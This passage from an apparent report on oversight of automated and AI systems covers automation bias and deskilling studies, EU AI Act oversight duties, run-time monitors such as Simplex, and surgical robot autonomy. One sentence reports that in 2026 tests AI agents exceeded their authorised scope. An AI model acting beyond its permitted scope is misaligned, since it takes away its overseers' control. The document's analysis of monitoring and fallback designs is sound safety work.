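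Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about the routine results apply here too, because most participants were students. Designers can reasonably treat the trade-off as a reason to test takeovers, but not as a prediction of how badly a particular crew would perform.

### Do experienced people lose their skill?

Colonoscopy provides the best-known recent evidence from real work. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

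In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they had already learned to work unaided.

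With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, higher than the 22.4 per cent the doctors achieved without it in the same months but lower than the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before they began using it. Budzyń and his co-authors suggest that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may therefore exaggerate its benefit if the doctors in the unaided group are already used to it.

The comparison over time was not randomised, however, and the software was not the only change. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. He also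 doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits.

Other results in the study make the harm to patients uncertain. The doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before and after (0.062 and 0.063). They found six cancers before and eight after, too few to establish whether they missed more.

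In a letter under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, which is a misjudgement about one case, from what they call skill reallocation. In skill reallocation, doctors gradually practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts of the work. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need when the tool is missing or wrong. In a published reply, three of the study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

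A longer study found that doctors' unaided detection didn't decline after AI software arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes the research by Okumura and colleagues, which covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years at one centre. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved, even in examinations without AI, while the rate for those who started lower did not change significantly.

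This study covered a longer period than the three months in Poland, so its result is more relevant to lasting skill. But it comes from a single centre, the research team included developers of the software, and, like the Polish study, it was not randomised. The two studies show that a loss of unaided performance is possible but not inevitable. A hospital that relies on its doctors as a backup should measure how well they perform without AI.

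### When does supervision help?

A supervisor needs information that doesn't come from the machine. If a blocked sensor line makes a patient's blood pressure look normal, a drug pump and a nurse watching its screen will both rely on the same false reading, but a nurse who examines the patient may notice that something is wrong. Radiologists can protect their independence by recording an opinion before they see a diagnostic program's suggestion, though this takes more time. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made results worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

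Independence isn't enough if the supervisor overrides the machine whenever they disagree. Suppose a program and a doctor each answer a yes-or-no question, and the program is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the doctor 2 per cent. If the doctor's answer always prevails, the final error rate is 2 per cent, and the hospital would do better to use the program alone.

A disagreement between the doctor and the program is more useful as a signal to look again. If their errors are independent, they disagree in about 3 per cent of cases and are both wrong in only 0.02 per cent. If a further test settles each disagreement and is right 90 per cent of the time, the final error rate falls to about 0.3 per cent, much lower than the rate for either alone.

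That gain shrinks if the doctor and the program tend to fail on the same cases. If the doctor is wrong in half the cases that the program gets wrong, and still wrong in 2 per cent of cases overall, both are wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases and no disagreement reveals the error. The final error rate is then about 0.7 per cent. A designer should therefore choose a supervisor whose errors differ from the machine's, even if another candidate is slightly more accurate overall.

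Supervisors also need enough time to understand the problem and act. Bainbridge thought people could handle a shutdown if they had several minutes to work out what was happening without danger. For somewhat faster failures, they could gain time with responses they had practised until they could do them without thinking. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

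Operators have to practise working without the automation. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that was too risky. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. People get less practice in normal operation as automation improves, so an organisation may have to spend more on training.

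Someone also has to test whether the supervisor is good enough. By the 3/*n* rule, a supervisor who has caught 30 machine errors in a row probably misses no more than about 10 per cent. If the machine errs in 1 per cent of cases, it will take about 3,000 cases to produce 30 errors, and someone else must check those cases for errors the supervisor missed. If the machine errs once in 100,000 cases, it will take about three million. For very reliable machines, most of the evidence about supervisors will have to come from simulated failures, even though people may be more alert in a simulation than on an ordinary night shift.

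### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

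The law covers some conditions for useful supervision better than others. The training it requires could include practice without the machine, and effective oversight implies enough time to intervene. But Article 14 has no general requirement that supervisors have their own source of information, or that their errors differ from the machine's. The closest it comes is its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, which usually requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

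Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and a warning might not have changed that. Article 14 sets no limit on how many errors a supervisor may miss or how many correct outputs they may override. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't "effective" unless it reduces harm, and could ask the provider for evidence, but the article doesn't specify what that evidence should be.

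These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in the electricity supply. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include financial trading, so Article 14 won't by itself require a bank to supervise a trading program.

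The requirement for a safe stop will be hard to meet in some of these systems. If a program that sorts scans stops, the radiologists can read the scans in the usual order. But a surgical robot that has just opened a blood vessel, or a controller balancing a power grid, cannot safely switch off. Their designers would have to provide a fallback that continues the essential work and a mechanism to activate it in time.

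## How can a machine's freedom of action be limited while it runs?

Engineers can limit a machine's freedom of action by placing a separate monitor between the machine and the equipment it controls. The monitor lets a command through if the system could still recover from its effects. Otherwise it blocks the command and switches control to a simpler, verified fallback. This method, called run-time assurance, doesn't require a supervisor to notice an error or engineers to prove that the machine is always right.

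### A simple controller behind a capable one

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed with colleagues. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved the slow program correct, but the fast one is too complex to prove correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not change, add or delete any, and then checks whether they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program's answer. The final list is therefore correct whatever faults the fast program has.

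It is often impossible to check that a command to an aircraft or a surgical tool is the right one, so Simplex checks only that the system can be kept stable afterwards. A capable but unproven controller proposes each command, and a monitor predicts the state it would lead to. If a simple, verified controller might not be able to keep the system stable from that state, the switching rule rejects the command. The system carries out all other commands, including poor ones.

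The Boeing 777's normal flight software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

Sha points out that the unproven component can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients press a button on a pump to give themselves more of a painkiller that can be lethal. Nobody can verify how a patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

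Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works despite the faults they have planned for. Protection from corruption is especially important when the complex part is an AI model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's capability (what it can propose) from its authority to affect the physical system. In several tests in 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope, which supports enforcing limits outside the model.

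### How early does the monitor have to act?

Suppose a surgical tool is moving at 2 mm/s towards a boundary it must not cross. The monitor takes 0.1 seconds to detect the danger and apply the brake, and the tool travels 0.2 mm in that time. It then needs another 0.3 mm to stop. The monitor therefore has to trigger the stop at least 0.5 mm before the boundary. If it waited until the tool was 0.2 mm away, the tool would stop 0.3 mm beyond the boundary.

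At speed *v*, with a delay *t* and a constant braking deceleration *a*, the distance needed is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

In this example *a* is about 6.7 mm/s². The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a faster tool needs much more room:

| Speed | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/s | 0.1 mm | 0.075 mm | 0.175 mm |
| 2 mm/s | 0.2 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.5 mm |
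| 4 mm/s | 0.4 mm | 1.2 mm | 1.6 mm |

A system can be in danger before it has broken any safety rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. The paper distinguishes the states that satisfy the safety rules now from the smaller set of safe states, from which the controller can keep satisfying them indefinitely. The monitor has to keep the system in the smaller set.

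For a tool moving in a straight line, engineers can calculate that set in advance. For an aircraft flying among mountains, the calculation may be too difficult. Before accepting a command, the monitor can instead predict the next state and simulate the fallback from there. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a known safe state, the monitor accepts the command. The prediction becomes less reliable as the simulated path gets longer.

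Simulation can even make an unproven backup controller usable. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the backup controller is safe. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

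Run-time assurance has saved a pilot's life. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case the machine supervised a person, and it could act within seconds because it had only one manoeuvre to perform.

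### How much testing does it save?

Suppose a complex controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail to contain one in every 10,000 of these commands. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an accident happens about once in 10 million hours. As with nuclear safety software, 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support the one-in-10,000 figure. Testers would need 30 million failure-free hours to show the same accident rate by testing the whole machine.

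Even this rate is ten times higher than Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Proof could help close the gap, because the monitor and fallback can be simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat this analysis when developers update the complex controller, which is useful for products whose software changes every month. But an update could make dangerous commands more frequent, so engineers still need evidence about the controller itself.

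### Why design-time risk analysis isn't enough

Engineers traditionally list the hazards a system might face and design ways to detect, contain and recover from each one. Sifakis and Harel accept that this works for aircraft and factories but think it is inadequate for autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings. They cite an inventory for autonomous vehicles that includes 176 types of hazard, which could form 15,400 pairs. Many hazards also come from people or animals behaving in ways nobody foresaw.

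A monitor doesn't need a list of causes, because it can stop the surgical tool 0.5 mm before the boundary whether the danger comes from a software fault, a bad plan or a surgeon's slip. Engineers still have to determine in advance which boundaries matter, so run-time assurance changes risk analysis without replacing it. Sifakis and Harel would keep the traditional method for hazards that are easy to identify, such as motor failure.

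One approach combines run-time assurance with a hybrid design, in which learned components interpret the surroundings and components based on explicit models make the decisions. The decisions fall into three levels with different time scales. For a car, the lowest level keeps a safe distance from obstacles, the middle level carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the highest level completes the journey. Engineers can often express the lowest-level goals mathematically and meet them with established control methods. The goals for manoeuvres are the hardest to meet, because the car has to stay safe while other road users behave unpredictably.

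This separation lets engineers prove that a component such as collision avoidance works correctly if the learned parts do, which Sifakis and Harel call "relative correctness". The monitor provides some protection when the learned parts fail. The three levels are hard to coordinate, since a manoeuvre may require the car to accelerate just when the lowest level requires it to slow down. Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that there are still no conclusive results on how well such a hierarchy works in real systems.

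### Narrower conditions and slower actions

A machine can sometimes work with less human help if it performs fewer functions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off between a system's level of autonomy and its scope, the range of functions it performs autonomously. A vacuum cleaner that also schedules its own cleaning has a wider scope than one that only crosses a room and avoids obstacles. Restricting where a machine operates can also help. Sifakis and Harel point out that a vehicle confined to a fixed site meets far fewer unpredictable situations, and that equipment installed there can improve its perception.

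The machine also has to detect when the permitted conditions no longer hold. Zheng and colleagues propose that designers write down the assumptions behind each learned component, such as the quality of its sensors, and have the component output "unknown" when those assumptions fail. If heavy rain starts on the site, the vehicle can't get out of it immediately, so its fallback has to work in the rain for at least long enough to bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

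Rate limits restrict how quickly a machine can change something. Suppose a pump that controls a patient's blood pressure can raise the dose by at most 10 per cent a minute. If a fault makes it keep raising the dose, a nurse who arrives after four minutes will find the dose no more than 46 per cent too high. But the pump would also need more than seven minutes to double the dose in an emergency, which may be too slow.

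A limit can also depend on how close the danger is. In the surgical example, the monitor could cap the tool's speed at 2 mm/s when it is 0.5 mm from the boundary and at 1 mm/s when it is 0.175 mm away. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar cap for a spacecraft approaching another. They also describe filters that change each command only as much as safety requires. These filters avoid sudden switches between full power and full braking, but need more computation.

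### When stopping is dangerous

A good fallback keeps the system safe until someone can resolve the problem. A car can often brake to a halt, and a drone may be able to hover. An aeroplane must keep moving, so it may circle safely, while a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays clear of other objects. Some of these fallbacks work only for a limited time. For example, an aeroplane can circle only until it runs low on fuel.

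The blood-pressure pump can't safely stop, so its fallback might be a conventional controller that adjusts the dose within a narrow range and calls a doctor. A surgical robot may be able to pause safely with its tool held still before it opens a blood vessel but not afterwards, so the monitor should block the cut unless a person or a second device is ready to control the bleeding.

Other industries have fallbacks suited to their own work: exchanges halt trading, protective relays disconnect faulty grid equipment, and drug plants divert faulty material.

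Designers also have to choose when to return control to the complex controller. Sifakis and Harel describe Simplex as shutting the system down after a hazard, and propose a design that provides a minimal service and switches back once the complex controller has recovered. In Sha's own account of Simplex, however, the simple controller continues the essential work. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the simple controller in the traditional design stays in control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control and retrain the neural network that made the error, and they applied it to a ground robot and an artificial pancreas.

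If control returns too soon, the system may switch back and forth. Auto GCAS continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. For less familiar faults, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a person could assess the problem before returning control.

### Where run-time assurance breaks down

The monitor needs accurate information about where the danger is. If a surgical robot's estimate of the boundary may be wrong by up to 1 mm, engineers can increase the stopping margin from 0.5 to 1.5 mm. But if the vision software has missed an artery, a monitor that relies on the same software will miss it too, and no margin around the detected boundaries will protect it.

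A second copy of the software wouldn't solve this. Learned components often share faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex approach to perception and combines different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce them. The sensors can still fail. With faulty navigation data, Auto GCAS might roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers required it not to act if a system it depends on has failed. This prevents a dangerous manoeuvre, but leaves the pilot without Auto GCAS's protection.

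Some tasks have no safe region that a monitor can check. Zheng and colleagues note that even an instruction such as "select a safe landing site" has a precise meaning only in context, and that some properties depend on future events or on information that isn't available during operation. In radiodiagnosis, a monitor could check that a scan shows the right body part, but it couldn't confirm the diagnosis unless it could reliably diagnose the patient itself. Deferral and later checks on a sample of cases are more useful for such work.

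Where engineers can define a safe region, their calculation may exclude many safe states, so the monitor interrupts the machine unnecessarily. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and wrongly intervenes in only one check in a million will still do so about six times a week. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its engineers therefore asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded from these tests that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it came within the last 1.5 seconds in which recovery was possible.

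A wide margin can also prevent a machine from finishing its job. Suppose a robot has to remove a ball of tissue 20 mm across without crossing its boundary. If the robot's estimate of the boundary may be wrong by 1 mm, it has to leave the outer 1 mm, about 27 per cent of the tissue, untouched however slowly it moves.

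## How much of a brain operation should a machine perform?

A machine can reasonably perform the steps of a brain operation that depend on the position of the skull, such as lining up an instrument with a planned path. The surgeon should still remove tissue and deal with bleeding, because the brain moves during an open operation. Robots that adapt to moving tissue as they cut or stitch have so far worked mostly in a few animals and in dead organs.

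Some steps in brain surgery suit machines much better than others, although Sifakis charted the surgery as one task. The steps also differ between operations. To find where a patient's seizures begin, surgeons pass thin electrodes into the brain through small holes in the skull, a procedure called stereoelectroencephalography (SEEG). To remove a tumour, they usually make a larger opening in the skull and cut the tissue by hand.

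| Step | What machines typically do in 2026 | What remains with the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Scan the head and combine the scans into a three-dimensional map | Identifying the target |
| Planning the path | Display possible paths and sometimes suggest one | Choosing or approving each path |
| Registration | Match the map to the patient's head on the table | Checking the match |
| Positioning | Bring a guide to the planned line and hold it there | Approving the position |
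| Drilling | Keep the drill pointing in the right direction | Drilling and stopping at the right depth |
| Placing an electrode | Hold the guide and supply the planned depth | Inserting and securing the electrode |
| Removing tissue | Show where the instrument is on the map | Judging where the tumour ends, and cutting |
| Responding to bleeding | Display blood pressure and other signs | Finding the source and stopping it |

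Registration determines how useful a precise robot can be. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, describe how NeuroMate, a robotic arm for brain surgery, can register a scan to the patient without a frame fixed to the head. An ultrasound system locates markers on the patient's head, and software compares them with the same markers in the scan. In trials, the error was less than 2 mm. Any registration error carries over to later steps. For example, if the scan is rotated by one degree relative to the head, a target 80 mm from the centre of rotation will be 1.4 mm out of place, however accurately the arm moves.

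### Why the map becomes wrong

Brain shift is the movement of brain tissue away from its position in the scans. When a surgeon opens the skull and the membranes beneath it, fluid drains out and the brain can sag. It may also swell, and tissue can move into the space left by a removed tumour. The skull doesn't change shape, so the registration can still look correct even when the map of the brain is wrong.

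Suppose a plan keeps the cutting tool at least 3 mm from an artery, but the artery then moves 4 mm towards the tool. Part of the artery now lies inside the area the robot is supposed to cut. A forbidden region around the artery will protect it only if the region's boundary moves with the tissue.

Yip and Das conclude that surgeons need images taken during the operation to account for such changes. Surgeons can correct the map with a new MRI scan or ultrasound image, but it starts to go out of date again when they resume cutting. A robot that removed a tumour by itself would need frequent images and software that could reliably track the tissue between them.

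Brain shift is a smaller problem in SEEG because little fluid escapes through the small holes. It is also much less of a problem in radiosurgery, which destroys tumours with beams of radiation while the skull stays closed. Machines have taken on more of the work in these two procedures than in open surgery.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. The table follows the summary in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) and adds examples from brain surgery where they exist.

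| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci robot, which surgeons use mainly outside the brain |
| 1: robot assistance | Guides or restrains the tool while the surgeon stays in control | Cirq, an arm that aligns electrodes |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs a specific task after the surgeon starts it | NeuroMate, if moving itself into position counts as a task |
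| 3: conditional autonomy | Produces a plan and carries it out after a person approves it | CyberKnife, a radiosurgery robot |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None in open brain surgery |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a person | None |

CyberKnife's software generates a treatment plan, which the doctor adjusts before the machine carries it out. The machine takes X-rays during treatment and corrects its aim when the patient moves. Saeidi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that CyberKnife had the most advanced autonomous capabilities of any surgical robot, but pointed out that it never touches the patient and treats tissue enclosed in rigid bone. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* gives cancer removal as an example of what might be possible at level 4, where a robot could revise its own plan while operating.

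Researchers often assign the same kind of machine to different levels. Saeidi and colleagues put da Vinci at level 0, while *Surgery 4.0* puts remotely controlled robots like da Vinci at level 1. *Surgery 4.0* also puts robots that mill bone for joint implants at level 4, but Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) put one such robot at level 3 in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*.

According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, an international technical report on medical equipment avoids some of this confusion by describing autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. With CyberKnife, the machine generates and executes the plan, the doctor selects it, and both monitor the treatment. In a tumour operation, a navigation system helps with monitoring, but the surgeon does most of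 the rest.

Lee and colleagues examined 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots with new capabilities. For autonomy, they rated 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The level 3 robots milled bone, took prostate biopsies and harvested hair follicles. None of the neurosurgical robots was above level 1.

The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 because they were substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, which manufacturers can demonstrate without testing on patients. Only 19 had clinical data in their records, though these included all three level 3 robots. A hospital therefore can't assume that a cleared robot has been tested on patients. Lee and colleagues also warn that the risk depends on the procedure as well as the robot's level of autonomy.

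AquaBeam, one of the level 2 robots, cuts away prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon uses a camera and ultrasound to complete a treatment map. So robots can cut soft tissue automatically, but a similar robot for brain tumours would have to keep its map accurate as the brain shifted.

### How accurately do robots place electrodes?

Robotic SEEG has been studied in far more patients. *Robotic-Assisted Stereoelectroencephalography*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies, covers 855 patients and 8,184 electrodes. On average, electrodes entered the skull 1.48 mm from the planned point and ended 2.13 mm from the target. Complications occurred in 7.69 per cent of cases, or 60 patients, but 85 per cent of these complications caused no symptoms, so about nine patients had symptoms.

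We can't tell from these averages whether robots improve on the alternative, in which surgeons place electrodes using a metal frame fixed to the patient's head. *Robot-assisted versus frame-based stereoelectroencephalography (sEEG) electrode implantation in drug-resistant epilepsy* (Abbas, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) combined eight studies that compared the two methods, covering 310 robot-assisted cases and 448 frame-based ones.

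| Outcome | Robot minus frame | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from planned entry point | −1.35 mm | −2.74 to 0.04 mm |
| Distance from target | −0.02 mm | −0.57 to 0.53 mm |
| Length of operation | −32.6 minutes | −47.9 to −17.2 minutes |
| Time per electrode | −6.6 minutes | −8.1 to −5.0 minutes |

Robots clearly shortened the operations, but neither measure of accuracy differed significantly. The robots' average error at the target could have been about half a millimetre smaller or larger. Complication rates didn't differ significantly, though the studies were too small to rule out a difference in rare, serious complications. If 1 per cent of patients have a serious bleed, for instance, researchers would expect only about three cases among 310.

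All eight studies used existing hospital records, and none assigned patients to a method at random. Some of the time saved could have come from teams gaining experience or from hospitals choosing different patients for each method. Abbas and colleagues also found that some studies timed the operation from the first incision and others from the fitting of the frame.

Accuracy varies between hospitals that use the same equipment. *Robotic Arm Alignment System for Electrode Implantation in Invasive Epilepsy Monitoring* reports an average entry error of 1.36 mm in nine patients, using the Cirq arm with MRI during the operation for registration. *Clinical experiences and accuracy of stereoelectroencephalography using the robotic arm Cirq* reports an average entry error of 3.2 mm in eight cases. A hospital should therefore measure its own errors before it decides how close to a blood vessel an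 electrode's path may pass.

It should also count errors per patient, not just per electrode. *How I do it* describes 68 patients at one hospital who received 952 electrodes, an average of 14 each. Three patients had bleeding inside the skull, which is 0.31 per cent of electrodes but 4.4 per cent of patients. One of them bled when the team removed an electrode, and needed surgery for it. No such bleeding occurred while the robot was helping to insert electrodes, but by the rule for trials without a failure, zero cases in 68 patients is still compatible with a rate of up to 4.3 per cent.

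### Stitching a bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches two ends of bowel together. Saeidi and colleagues gave it a three-dimensional camera and a neural network that detected pauses in the patient's breathing. STAR tracked markers on the tissue, proposed plans for the stitches and carried out the one the operator selected. After each stitch, it scanned the bowel again. If the tissue had moved by more than 3 mm, it prompted the operator to start a new plan.

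The researchers first compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. Four surgeons did the task in two ways, by hand with long instruments passed through small openings and with a da Vinci robot.

| Measure | STAR | Surgeons by hand | Surgeons with da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowels stitched | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra needle attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
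| Variation in spacing between stitches | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

STAR was more consistent, but it didn't do as well in live animals. In four pigs it made 86 stitches, and the operator had to correct its position for 29 of them, by an average of 3.85 mm. For safety, the operator also had to approve each firing of the needle. STAR took 62 minutes on average, while a surgeon working by hand on a fifth pig took less than 26.

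A week later, the researchers tested the healed bowels at pressures of up to 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held at that pressure, but STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons in leak-free stitching. The pig results don't support that conclusion well, because two of STAR's four joins leaked at low pressure and there was only one surgeon's join for comparison.

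### Clipping a gallbladder

STAR's designers wrote its planning method themselves. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a robot to imitate people. It tested the robot on the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon closes two tubes with clips and cuts them.

The training data came from about 17 hours of work on 34 gallbladders taken from pigs, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. One neural network learned from these recordings to choose a plain-language instruction every three seconds, such as to grab the gallbladder. A second network learned to turn the instruction into about two seconds of movement. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the researchers taught the robot to recover from errors by deliberately putting it in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrating the correction.

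The robot then worked on eight gallbladders it hadn't encountered in training and completed all 17 steps on each without anyone correcting it. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one case, the clip applier was heading for both tubes until a new instruction redirected it to one. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools.

The robot was about 41 per cent slower than a surgeon. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that they had compared it with only one surgeon, and had run it slowly so that they could intervene if something went wrong.

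Eight successes in eight trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. Counting all 136 steps separately gives an upper bound of 2.2 per cent per step, but an operation needs 17 successful steps in a row, so the chance of at least one failure could still be as high as 31 per cent. Bringing the bound for a whole operation below 1 per cent would take 299 operations without a failure.

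The result also applies only to the version of SRT-H that was tested. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes later tests of a single-camera version, both on the real robot and in a simulator. Failures in the simulator included the scissors missing the tube and the robot cutting the wrong one.

### Operating on live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of an appendix removal in four live rabbits. They then trained a neural network on the recordings and used it to control two robotic arms operating on four other live rabbits.

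The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time to grasp the appendix, lift it and cut it with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it touched any tissue, and people finished the operation by hand. All four survived the following week. The researchers blamed the failure on the arm's controller, not the neural network, but a patient would need both to work. One failure in four trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 75 per cent.

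The surgeon placed the instruments, told the robot which stage of the operation it had reached, and could take control at any time. The researchers had wanted software to identify the stage from the camera images, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6 per cent of the time. In Sifakis's terms, the robot carried out much of the planning and movement, while the surgeon supplied an important part of the reflection. The heated instrument worked only when several conditions were met, including closed jaws and permission from the operator.

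Accuracy on recorded operations may be a poor measure of safety. In one series of preparatory simulations, the researchers retrained progressively more of the network that interpreted the images. Its predictions of the surgeon's recorded movements improved, but the share of runs in which the robot pushed dangerously hard rose from 6 to 69 per cent, so the most accurate network in the series was also the least safe.

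### Why these results don't carry over to the brain

STAR and SRT-H did well partly because they could try again. If STAR misses a stitch, the operator can adjust the needle and repeat the stitch, and if SRT-H's gripper misses the gallbladder, the robot can reach for it again. But nobody can put back healthy brain tissue that a robot has removed by mistake. A system that makes six corrections per procedure may be acceptable if every error is harmless, but its designers would have to show that its errors would also be harmless in the brain.

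The SRT-H robot had to find two tubes, and STAR followed markers on the edges of a bowel, but a brain tumour may have no clear edge, and the healthy tissue next to it may control speech or movement. STAR could also wait for a pause in breathing, when the bowel was nearly still. Brain shift doesn't reverse with each breath, so a robot can't wait for the tissue to return to its place on the map.

The evidence on bleeding is also limited. Kim and colleagues' robot still performed well when they used red dye to imitate the appearance of blood, but dye doesn't keep flowing from a damaged vessel, and dead gallbladders don't bleed or move with breathing. The operations on live pigs and rabbits were more realistic, but none of these experiments showed that a robot could find and stop unexpected bleeding by itself.

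Training data would be difficult to collect too. Yee and colleagues found that training the network on dead rabbits first gave almost no benefit once they had enough demonstrations from live ones. Their surgeon could rehearse the cut several times on each live rabbit with the current off, but a neurosurgeon can remove a tumour only once. Developers would therefore need recordings from many patients, including enough examples of rare emergencies.

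### The case for giving machines more

The strongest reason to automate more of brain surgery is that robots can be more precise where the anatomy is rigid. Yip and Das point out that robots don't get tired and can control movements to less than a millimetre, whereas people have hand tremors and lose attention when exhausted. Robots already mill bone for knee implants while a surgeon watches, so drilling the skull seems a more natural next step than removing a tumour. The robot would still need a reliable way to stop before it reached the brain.

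Better precision matters only if it improves results for patients. The electrode studies found that operations with a robot were faster, but not clearly more accurate or less prone to complications. That speed is a good reason to use a robot, but it does little to justify removing the surgeon. A randomised trial could test whether automating the drilling reduces harm.

Many places have too few surgeons. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* suggests that autonomous robots could help in emergencies and where no expert is available. But the experiments so far don't show that robots save surgeons' time. People supervised every experiment, and the STAR robot's operations on pigs took more than twice as long as the surgeon's.

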